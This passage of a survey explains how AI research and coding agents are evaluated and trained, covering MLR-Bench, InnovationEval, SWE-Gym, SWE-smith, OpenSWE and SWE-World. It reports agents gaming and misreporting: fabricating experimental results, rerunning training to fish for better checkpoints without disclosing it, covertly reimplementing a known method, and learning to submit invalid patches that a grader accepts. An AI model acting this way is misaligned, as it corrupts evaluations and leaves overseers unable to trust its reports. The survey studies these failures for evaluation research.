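Suppose the best known solution to a packing problem scores 0.90, and the agent's solution scores 0.88. The researchers have collected two known solutions, and the agent's differs from them by 0.7 and 0.4. Then G = −0.02 and N = 0.4. If 0.4 counts as high for this task, Zhang and colleagues would call the result a conceptual innovation, because it nearly matches the best score with a different approach.

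If the researchers had missed the second known solution, N would have been 0.7. A method can therefore look original only because its predecessor is missing from the collection. The distance D is also a judgement, since a coding model summarises the strategy behind each solution and a judge agent rates how different the strategies are.

Performance scores can't show whether a model has reproduced a known solution from memory, but N can help. Such a solution may perform very well, but its novelty should be close to zero as long as it is in the collection.

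Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025. The agents did much worse than the best human solutions. Some of their methods were unusual but not robust enough to perform well. Since it's easy to be original by doing something that barely works, N is informative only alongside G.

### Open-ended proposals graded by models

MLR-Bench's 201 topics come from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. The agent comes up with an idea, writes a proposal, runs experiments and writes a paper. Because there is no known result to compare the paper with, a grader called MLR-Judge averages the assessments of two language models. The models follow a rubric and can use the experiment records as well as the paper.

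*MLR-Bench* reports that language models were good at generating coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but that coding agents fabricated or invalidated their experimental results in about 80% of cases. That figure comes from experiments on only ten of the benchmark's topics, and Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of them, so the standard error is about 13 points. The finding is still a strong reason to give a grader the code and logs, because a paper with invented results can read well.

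MLR-Bench compared the scores of its model judge, MLR-Judge, with those of ten human experts and found high agreement. The difference between the model's scores and an expert's was not significantly larger than the difference between two experts' scores. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* questions this evidence because a test with few experts can easily miss a real difference.

When the agent chooses its own research question, a weak paper may result from a poor idea, poor execution or both. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, avoids this problem by having an existing paper's author supply the direction. The score then mainly reflects how well the agent carried out a project that a scientist considered worthwhile.

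### Rediscovering a recent method

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent something as good as a recent human method it has never seen. The human method was SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO uses written feedback, such as an error message that shows why a program failed, in addition to the usual numerical reward.

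*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a training technique that would beat a strong older one. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its technique slowed training considerably, and some of the improvement came from methods outside the scope of the task. Counting only the legitimate improvement and comparing results after similar training times reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

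Both models reran nearly identical training and kept the best results, which inflates scores by chance, as repeated calls to MLGym's `validate` do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which would take up much of the time such an agent is supposed to save.

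Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO without disclosing it. It also searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Its score therefore reflects how well it could implement a known method, and isn't comparable with Sol's. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither of these models matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

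Knowing the answer evidently helps, but it doesn't make the task easy, which agrees with ResearchGym's hint experiment. Because it helps, InnovationEval needs a new target paper for each generation of models to remain a test of invention. With only one target so far, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to SDPO being an unusually good method.

### Unpublished questions graded by their authors

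Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of prior knowledge by using two papers that weren't public yet. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote each paper stated its research question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budget. After the agent finished, they reviewed its paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

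The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits and full web access. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the authors gave its papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The logs show where the projects went wrong. The agent's first ideas were similar to the authors' own, but it dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both runs, the agent spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

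Language models reviewed the drafts repeatedly and identified many of the flaws that the authors later raised. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and never started over with a new approach. However, the final papers contained no fabricated findings. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case.

The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to test whether the OpenClaw scaffold had caused the failures. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. The scaffold alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failures.

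Two research questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agent also had to submit a paper, so it couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections entirely, because some faults were obvious, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit.

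### Metrics and judgement

A metric is easy to apply and gives the same result every time, so it is better for comparing two models or scaffolds over many runs. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as progress, and the score reflects only indirectly how well an agent chooses a hypothesis, decides what evidence would settle a question and recognises a dead end. This probably helps explain why agents can beat experts at speeding up a training program but still write papers that experts reject.

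Metrics also depend on more judgement than they seem to. Epoch AI's researchers had to decide which of Sol's improvements were within the rules. METR had to decide how to count cheating, and that choice alone changed its estimate more than twentyfold. Reports of such scores should therefore state the rules for valid attempts and include results under any reasonable alternative rules.

Expert review can cover the whole project, but reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. When AI-written papers are reviewed blind, a developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Researchers who have studied the same question can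 judge the work much better, but their reviews take days, and once their own paper is public, an agent could find the answer there.

Language models can review far more papers than experts can, but they also make errors. In the shadow evaluations, they mostly recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the authors considered clear failures. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and it is unclear whether the models could recognise good research. Anyone using a model to grade research should first test it on papers of known quality, including some good ones.

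## SWE-Gym: GitHub issues with runnable tests

When programmers fix a bug in an open-source project, they often add a test that fails without the fix, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. SWE-Gym turns 2,438 such changes into tasks. It uses SWE-bench's task format, but for training agents instead of testing them. Pan and colleagues therefore report their main results as SWE-bench scores for models they trained on SWE-Gym.

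### The task format

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change through a pull request, which the project's maintainers can review and merge. To build *SWE-bench*, the original benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Of these, 11,407 had been merged, resolved an issue and changed a test file. The researchers ran the tests before and after each of these changes and kept the 2,294 tasks where everything installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing.

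The record below is for an invented task in a small labelling library. Real records store the patches with file names and line numbers.

```
repo:               example/labels
base_commit:        4f1c9ab
problem_statement:  split_labels("red, blue") returns "red" and " blue".
                    The second label shouldn't start with a space.
patch:              -  return text.split(",")
                    +  return [x.strip() for x in text.split(",")]
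test_patch:         +  def test_space_after_comma():
                    +      assert split_labels("red, blue") == ["red", "blue"]
FAIL_TO_PASS:       test_space_after_comma
PASS_TO_PASS:       test_no_space, test_two_words
```

The agent receives the problem statement and a snapshot of the repository at `base_commit`, just before the fix. The human patch and the new tests stay hidden. The last two lists come from running the tests without the human patch and then with it.

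| Test | What it checks | Without the patch | With the patch | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_space_after_comma` | "red, blue" gives "red" and "blue" | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |
| `test_no_space` | "red,blue" gives "red" and "blue" | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| `test_two_words` | "dark red,blue" gives "dark red" and "blue" | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| `test_download` | the library can fetch labels from a server | fails | fails | ignored |

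Fail-to-pass tests show whether the agent resolved the issue, and pass-to-pass tests show whether it broke something that used to work. `test_download` fails both times because the container has no internet connection, so its result can't be used to judge the agent's work.

To grade an attempt, the grader restores the snapshot, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the human contributor had changed. The attempt succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that never runs counts as failed. Here are three possible replacements for the faulty line:

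| Agent's code | `test_space_after_comma` | `test_no_space` | `test_two_words` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `text.split(", ")` | passes | fails | fails | not resolved |
| `text.replace(" ", "").split(",")` | passes | passes | fails | not resolved |
| `re.split(", *", text)` | passes | passes | passes | resolved |

The first patch handles the example in the issue but no longer separates labels that have no space between them. The second turns "dark red" into "darkred". The third passes the tests even though it differs from the human patch, because the tests only check what the code does. It would leave the space in "red ,blue", which the human patch removes, but no test covers that case.

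Hidden tests can also be unfair. If the human patch introduces a function and the tests call it by name, an agent would have to guess the name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests produced missing-name errors before the fix, but many faulty tests got past this filter. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. This screening produced SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task set that Pan and colleagues used for their main results.

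### From 358 repositories to 11

Pan and colleagues first searched GitHub for Python repositories created before July 2022 with more than 500 stars, 500 pull requests and 100 contributors, and found 358. They used SWE-bench's extraction script to turn these repositories' pull requests into 64,689 instances, which they released as SWE-Gym Raw. Each instance has an issue, the code and a human solution, but it has no working installation, and its tests may not be able to judge whether a solution is correct.

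Installation was the hard part, because a five-year-old version of a Python project may need equally old versions of a dozen other packages, and there is no universal way to find out which. SWE-Gym therefore concentrates on 11 repositories with many issues. Each issue was first matched to its release, partly by script, so that releases could be set up one at a time without repeating work. The dependencies were then configured by hand, following the configuration files, test scripts and documentation that the repository contained when the issue was written.

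The last step was to run the tests with and without the human patch and keep only the tasks where the patch made more tests pass, which left 2,438. This check confirms that each task has a solution and that the solution changes the test results, but not that a different correct solution would pass the tests or that the issue gives an agent enough information to find a correct solution.

Building SWE-Gym took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 CPU core-hours, and the container images take up 6 terabytes. That comes to about five minutes of human work, four core-hours and 2.5 gigabytes per finished task. The human work is the main obstacle to enlarging the collection, as *MEnvAgent* (2026) also points out. Later projects have automated much of this work, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) has 45,320 environments.

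Automating environment setup can bias which tasks a dataset includes. Pan and colleagues describe a project by the company Nebius that ran one general installation script on every task and discarded the failures. It produced 6,415 tasks, but this method tends to exclude software with complicated dependencies. SWE-Gym reduces that bias by configuring environments by hand, but it covers only 11 repositories, and nearly a third of its tasks come from the data-analysis library pandas.

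### Larger changes than in SWE-bench

The table compares the average task in SWE-Gym with the average task in SWE-bench's test set, using Pan and colleagues' counts.

| Average per task | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the issue | 239.8 | 195.1 |
| Files in the repository, without tests | 971 | 2,944 |
| Lines of code, without tests | 340,675 | 363,728 |
| Lines changed by the human patch | 69.8 | 32.8 |
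| Files changed | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Functions changed | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| All tests | 760.8 | 132.5 |

On average, SWE-Gym's human patches are about twice as long as SWE-bench's, and its graders run almost six times as many tests. But a few very large tasks can raise these averages a lot. In SWE-bench, the average patch changes 32.8 lines while the median is about 15, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test.

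Pan and colleagues consider SWE-Gym's tasks harder on average, since models also score consistently lower on them. They suggest that this is partly because of complex repositories such as pandas, and that developers may have tuned models and scaffolds to SWE-bench. Scores may also be lower because some tasks are unclear or have unfair tests, since SWE-Gym wasn't screened the way SWE-bench Verified was. A failure on a SWE-Gym task is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than a failure on a screened task.

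For quick experiments there is also SWE-Gym Lite, with 230 easier tasks. Their human patches change a single file and 10.6 lines on average.

### Training on successful attempts

Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Gym's tasks using OpenHands, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and a file editor and lets it plan its own work. They saved each trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed and did. Of about 6,000 attempts, 491 passed the tests. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, to imitate the successful trajectories.

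This method is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, because the tests reject the failed attempts before training begins. In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i passed the tests and 0 if it failed, aₜ is an action in that attempt, hₜ is everything that came before it, and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the action. A failed attempt is multiplied by zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Reinforcement learning can also use failures, by making the actions in them less likely.

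The table gives resolve rates in per cent before and after training. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 fairly self-contained tasks.

| Model size | Verified, before | Verified, after | Lite, before | Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 billion | 4.0 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 15.3 |

SWE-Gym and SWE-bench use different repositories, so the models can't have improved by memorising the test projects. They also got stuck less often after training. The 32-billion-parameter model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the Verified tasks before training and 23.8% after. For the smallest model, the share fell from 39.6% to 21.0%.

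Much of the gain may have come from learning to work in OpenHands. Pan and colleagues also tested the untrained 32-billion-parameter model in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages. There it resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite, slightly more than the trained model resolved in OpenHands. The untrained model could evidently already repair a fair number of bugs, but not when it had to organise the work itself.

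The experiment used only a small part of SWE-Gym. The 491 successful trajectories covered 294 of the 2,438 tasks. GPT-4o produced 424 of these trajectories, although on SWE-Gym Lite, with the same limit of 50 turns, it completed only 8.3% of the tasks and Claude completed 29.1%. Results improved steadily when training used a quarter, a half and then all of the trajectories, especially for the largest model. Pan and colleagues conclude that the budget for collecting trajectories, not the number of tasks, limited performance.

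### Learning without a stronger teacher

Training a model to imitate GPT-4o and Claude depends on having better models to copy. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could improve by imitating its own successful attempts, and the results differed by scaffold.

In OpenHands, the trained 32-billion-parameter model made six attempts at each SWE-Gym task and produced 868 successful trajectories. The researchers combined these with the original 491 and trained the base model again. The resulting model resolved 8.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, down from 15.3% with the original trajectories alone. The difference is about 20 of 300 tasks, which is probably too large to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues suggest that a more advanced learning algorithm or a stronger base model might give better results.

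In Moatless Tools, the untrained models made 30 attempts at each task in SWE-Gym Lite and then trained on their successes. The researchers ran two rounds of this. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite. The larger model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round, a gain of two tasks, and did not improve in the second. With 300 test tasks, the standard error of a score near 10% is about 1.7 points, so the smaller model's gain is only weak evidence of improvement.

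Easy tasks dominate the data this method produces. A model might solve an easy task in all 30 attempts and a hard one only once, so it would mostly practise what it can already do. In the Moatless experiment, the researchers kept at most two successes per task, preferring the shortest. For the smaller model, this reduced one training set from 172 trajectories to 62. The resolve rate was 9.7% with the limit and 9.3% without it, a difference of about one task. The clearest benefit was therefore faster training.

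### Choosing among attempts with a verifier

Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a user could run the agent several times and keep the best patch. Outside a benchmark, there are no hidden tests to identify that patch, but the user can choose with a trajectory verifier, a model that reads the record of an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded.

Pan and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for this. Its training data had 1,318 successful trajectories and the same number of failures, labelled by SWE-Gym's tests. Some came from GPT-4o and Claude and the rest from the trained agent. The verifier reads a trajectory and answers YES or NO, and its score is

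r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

If the verifier gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, the attempt's score is r = 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The runner collects k attempts at a task and submits the one with the highest score.

Suppose the three patches for `split_labels` came from three attempts, and the verifier gave them scores of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.75. It would choose the second, which turns "dark red" into "darkred" and fails. Pass@3 would count the task as solved because one of the three attempts succeeded, but Best@3 would count it as failed because only the chosen attempt counts. Pass@k is therefore the highest Best@k that any verifier could reach with the same attempts. The table shows both measures on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent.

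| Attempts per task | Pass@k | Best@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 37.8 | 29.8 |
| 16 | 42.8 | 32.0 |

With 16 attempts, a perfect verifier would have added 22.2 points, and this one added 11.4, about half as much. The agent and verifier together reached 32.0% using those 16 attempts, so this score shouldn't be compared with another agent's score from a single attempt.

With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, whereas one trained on the mixture reached 27%. Training only a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole model, raised this to 29.8%. The researchers compared these versions on SWE-bench Verified, so choosing the best one probably inflated the headline score slightly, as choosing a model on MLGym's test set does.

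*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used the same YES-or-NO method with far more data, including trajectories from SWE-Gym's tasks. Choosing among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The paper also found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could do worse as the number of attempts grew. Each extra attempt is another chance for the verifier to score a bad patch very highly, and one such mistake is enough to fail the task. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on only 2,636 examples, but its results were still improving at 16 attempts, so the threshold probably depends on the agent and the data.

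A verifier that is good at choosing among an agent's attempts may still be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved an agent's score by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the verifiers' scores as rewards, training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. Choosing well only requires ranking a good attempt first, but a learning algorithm uses the scores of all the attempts. The verifier must therefore also separate the other successes from the failures, and about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 should succeed. Both properties are worth measuring before using a verifier for rewards.

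More recent verifiers can work without special training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a general model rate attempts on a 20-level scale, but calculates the score from the probabilities of all the levels instead of using only the most likely one. If the model gives levels 16 and 17 a probability of one half each, the score is 16.5. This reduces ties, which affected 27% of comparisons with an ordinary model judge on Terminal-Bench. The method also averages several ratings and uses separate criteria, and it reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

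### How the results look now

When Pan and colleagues published their results in December 2024, 32.0% was the best score on SWE-bench Verified for a system with public model weights. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists later results from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, none of which involved selecting among several attempts.

| Trained model | Scaffold | Training | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
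| SWE-Gym-32B | OpenHands | imitation | 20.6 |
| R2E-Gym-32B | R2E-Gym | imitation | 34.4 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent | imitation | 40.2 |
| SWE-Master-32B | R2E-Gym | imitation | 57.8 |
| SWE-Master-32B | R2E-Gym | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.4 |

All rows use the same base model, so the differences come from the training and the scaffolds. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in reinforcement learning, which added 3.6 points. It added 5.8 points for a much smaller model. Pan and colleagues had named large-scale reinforcement learning as a promising next step after modest results with self-improvement.

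SWE-bench Verified has also become less useful as a test. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who screened its tasks estimated that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Such exposure is unlikely to explain the rise from 7.0% to 20.6% after training on SWE-Gym, because both scores came from the same base model. Exposure is a bigger problem when comparing models from different developers.

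Researchers still use SWE-Gym for its original purpose, and *SWE-growth* (2026) describes it as an environment for training agents and verifiers. It is a poor choice for testing new models because its tasks and solutions are public, and developers may have deliberately trained their models on them. A high resolve rate could mean only that the model was trained on those tasks.

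## Producing software-engineering tasks in large numbers

As with SWE-Gym, the slowest part of building such a collection is getting old repositories to run. If a project from 2021 lists `numpy` without a version, the installer `pip` fetches the newest numpy, which may lack functions that the project calls. The tests then fail for reasons unrelated to the issue. Two commits (saved changes) in the same repository can also need different packages. Agents struggle with setup too. In GitTaskBench, a benchmark where agents have to set up the repository themselves, they failed in 65% of cases before starting on the issue (cited in *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

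Researchers have responded in four ways. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) gets more tasks out of each repository by using commits that have no associated issue. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) inserts bugs into code that already runs. *SWE-rebench* (2025), RepoLaunch and *daVinci-Env* (which produced the OpenSWE collection) automate the installation of real repositories. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) uses a model to predict what the code would do, which removes the need to install it.

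| Collection | Issue | Code | Bug | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | written by a model | real | real | real, or written by a model if the commit has none |
| SWE-smith | written by a model | real | inserted | real |
| SWE-rebench, RepoLaunch | real | real | real | real |
| OpenSWE | real | real | real | real, with some additions by a model |
| SWE-World | real | real | real | real, but a model predicts their results |

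### Tasks from commits

SWE-Gym needs a pull request that resolves an issue and changes a test, which rules out most of a project's history, while R2E-Gym needs only a commit. Jain and colleagues use simple rules and a language model to pick out commits with interesting changes, and they find working build scripts partly by hand. They then run the commit's tests on the code before and after the change. If the commit has no tests, a model writes some that fail before the change and pass after it. Finally, a model writes the issue. Its issues were often generic when it was given only the code change, so they also gave it the failing tests and their error messages.

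R2E-Gym has 8,135 tasks. The training experiments used the 4,578 tasks from repositories that aren't in SWE-bench. These come from only 10 repositories, so R2E-Gym has more tasks than SWE-Gym but not a wider variety of projects.

The generated issues seem to work about as well as real ones for training. A model trained on 400 trajectories with generated issues resolved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for a model trained on 400 trajectories with real issues. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so generated issues could still be slightly worse. They may also be more precise than users' complaints, because their writer has seen the tests, which would make the tasks easier than real ones.

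### Combining tests with a model's judgement

Jain and colleagues also studied two verifiers for choosing among several attempts at a task. Their 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 64.4% of the tasks. The first verifier is a model that reads an attempt and answers YES or NO, as in SWE-Gym. The second is an agent that writes ten new tests for the issue and counts how many each patch passes. It also rules out patches that do worse than others on the project's existing tests.

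| Method of choosing | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Model's judgement | 42.8 |
| Tests | 43.7 |
| Both | 51.0 |

The two verifiers have different weaknesses. Tests often can't separate a good patch from a bad one. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The model always gives a finer score, but it relies heavily on the agent's own commentary. When it was given only the patch, without the record of the attempt, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt, the passages it attended to most included the agent's statement that the fix worked.

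The combined method keeps the n patches that the model rates highest and gives each a score of

s = tests passed + r

where r is the model's score between 0 and 1, with the same formula as in SWE-Gym.

Suppose three patches pass 8, 8 and 9 of the new tests, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. With n = 2, only the two patches with the highest model scores are kept, which removes the third. Adding each remaining patch's model score to the number of tests it passed gives 8.9 and 8.4, so the first patch wins. Test results determine the ranking of the remaining patches and the model's score breaks ties, but a patch with a very low model score can't win because of a faulty test. Writing more tests can also improve the choice more cheaply than making more attempts. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the resolve rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it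 to 49.3%.

### Inserting bugs into working code

SWE-smith (Yang et al.) installs a repository before creating tasks for it, whereas SWE-bench found tasks first and then tried to install the version of the repository that each one needed. In SWE-smith, an agent gets up to 100 steps to install the current version of a repository and run its tests. A person then spends about seven minutes checking the installation and keeps the repository if more than 80% of the tests pass. SWE-smith then creates hundreds of tasks in that one installation.

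In the invented labelling library from the previous section, SWE-smith could delete `.strip()` from the fixed `split_labels` function. `test_space_after_comma` would then fail, so the deletion would become a task, and a model would write an issue about the stray space. If the library had no such test, SWE-smith would discard the bug because nothing could confirm a repair.

The table lists the ways of creating a bug. For each one, the last column gives the SWE-bench Verified resolve rate of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 507 successful attempts at tasks made that way.

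| Source of the bug | Tasks | Candidates that break a test | Median lines changed | Resolve rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug on request | 17,887 | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7 |
| A program alters the code, for example by removing a condition | 15,641 | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6 |
| Several of these bugs together | 10,092 | 96.9% | 11 | not tested |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 4,173 | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8 |
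| A model undoes a real pull request | 2,344 | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2 |

Bugs that a model adds on request are the most numerous and apparently the least useful. The standard errors are about 1.5 to 2 points, so the ranking of the other three is unreliable. Having a model rewrite a function probably produces more natural mistakes, because the model is asked for correct code.

The whole collection has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. Building it took about 20 hours of human work and cost $1,360, or a few cents per task. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which scored 40.2% in the previous section's last table, was trained on 5,016 successful attempts at these tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

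Yang and colleagues also varied the issue text. Models trained with original issues scored 7.8%, and those trained with generated issues scored 7.7%. A model trained with issues that consisted of a failing test and its output scored 7.3%. Its training issues already included a test that reproduced the bug, and it tried to reproduce the bug itself on only 127 of 500 test tasks, compared with 379 for the model trained with generated issues.

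Inserted bugs are also limited to code that the tests cover, and fixing them restores a function that worked before, so the agent never has to design a new feature. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) records which functions each test exercises and inserts bugs only in those functions, which raised the share of usable bugs from 35.0% to 50.7% in 25 repositories. Installation still restricted the choice of projects, since only 77 of more than 1,000 repositories could be built and had tests that ran.

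### Automated installation

RepoLaunch divides a project's installation among several agents. One reads the documentation and picks a starting image with the right programming language. Another installs the packages, tries to run the tests, and searches the web when it hits an error. A third checks whether most tests pass and, if not, sends the work back. The last agent reduces the history to a short list of commands for rebuilding and testing the project, and writes a program that extracts each test's result from the output.

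*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that solves the `numpy` problem by putting a filter in front of `pip`. The filter hides every package version released after the commit, so a project from 2021 gets a 2021 version of `numpy`.

RepoLaunch builds about 78% of repositories successfully. People checked 100 builds its agents had approved and found two incomplete, both of which a later stage caught. But a successful build doesn't always yield a usable task. Li and colleagues began with 2,200 candidate issues in C and C++, and a model rejected 1,203 of them as unreliable. RepoLaunch built the repositories for 822 of the remaining 997 issues and produced working test commands for 710. Only 253 of those had a test that failed before the human fix and passed after it.

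Automatically built environments can also fail on other machines. *daVinci-Env* reports that SWE-rebench has about 21,300 Python tasks from 3,500 repositories. When the OpenSWE team ran the human fixes on its own servers, it had to drop about 2,500 of these tasks because the fixes didn't work there. Users of such a collection should run the human fixes before training or testing on it.

### OpenSWE

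OpenSWE, with 45,320 environments from over 12,800 Python repositories, is the largest of these collections that has real bugs and a working installation for every task. It started with about 572,000 pull requests, of which roughly one in 13 became an environment. Repositories needed only five GitHub stars, compared with 500 for SWE-Gym, so OpenSWE can include much smaller projects.

One agent collects setup instructions, another writes the recipe for the container, and a third writes the grading script. The third agent can add its own tests if the human-written ones miss part of the issue. The pipeline then checks that the script reports failure on the original code and success on the fixed code. Another agent looks for cheating, such as a script that always returns the expected result. The work took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

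Some poor tasks still pass these checks. In one, the issue specifies a check of the full commit hash, but the tests require a check of the first seven characters, so an agent that follows the issue fails. In another, the issue gives the file and the text to change, so the agent has almost nothing to work out.

To filter out such cases, the researchers had the model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times, and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. If p is the model's chance of solving a task, the chance of keeping the task is

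P(keep) = 4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)²

| Chance of solving the task | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.40 | 69% |
| 0.70 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 5% |

The filter removes nearly all easy tasks and all impossible ones. It also removes most of the very hard but valid tasks, because four attempts are too few to distinguish them from impossible ones. About 9,000 environments and 13,000 successful attempts remained after another $576,000 in spending, which brought the total cost to about $113 per training example. The researchers also discarded attempts that used `git pull`, which could have downloaded the real fix.

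They then trained the same base models on tasks from OpenSWE, SWE-rebench or both. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, averaged over two runs.

| Model size and scaffold | SWE-rebench | OpenSWE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, SWE-agent | 50.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| 32 billion, OpenHands | 51.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 72 billion, SWE-agent | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 72 billion, OpenHands | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

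OpenSWE is clearly better for the smaller model. For the larger model, its 2.6-point advantage could partly be noise, and so could the effect of adding SWE-rebench. *daVinci-Env* attributes the results to the quality and diversity of the environments. But OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks, and the paper doesn't state that the training sets were the same size. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on unfiltered tasks, so they don't show how much the expensive filtering contributed.

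### Predicting what the code would do

Many of an agent's actions, such as reading and editing files, don't require a working installation, so SWE-World performs them on real files. When the agent runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the output. A second model grades the final patch by writing a test report and then a verdict. Because nothing has to be installed, Sun and colleagues could include 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, but they needed real containers to collect training data for the two models.

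Both models can be wrong. The better grader agreed with the real tests on 77% of attempts, and 22% of the patches it accepted failed those tests. Predicted output also misleads agents. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it could run code, and 60.2% when it was given the best simulator's predictions instead. Real tests graded the patches in both cases.

Yet the simulated attempts were good training data. A model trained on 5,700 of them resolved 52.2% of tasks, while one trained on the same number from real containers resolved 51.4%. Some false output apparently does little harm in imitation learning, but it was much more harmful in reinforcement learning. When the grader judged patches without reasoning first, the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid patches that the grader accepted. With a grader that reasoned first, training stayed stable and the resolve rate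 rose to 55.0%.

Sun and colleagues also report 68.2% when the grader picks the best of eight attempts. This score isn't comparable with R2E-Gym's 51.0% because the grader, as they describe it, has access to the human fix and the hidden tests, which aren't available for a new bug.

### Beyond Python bug fixes

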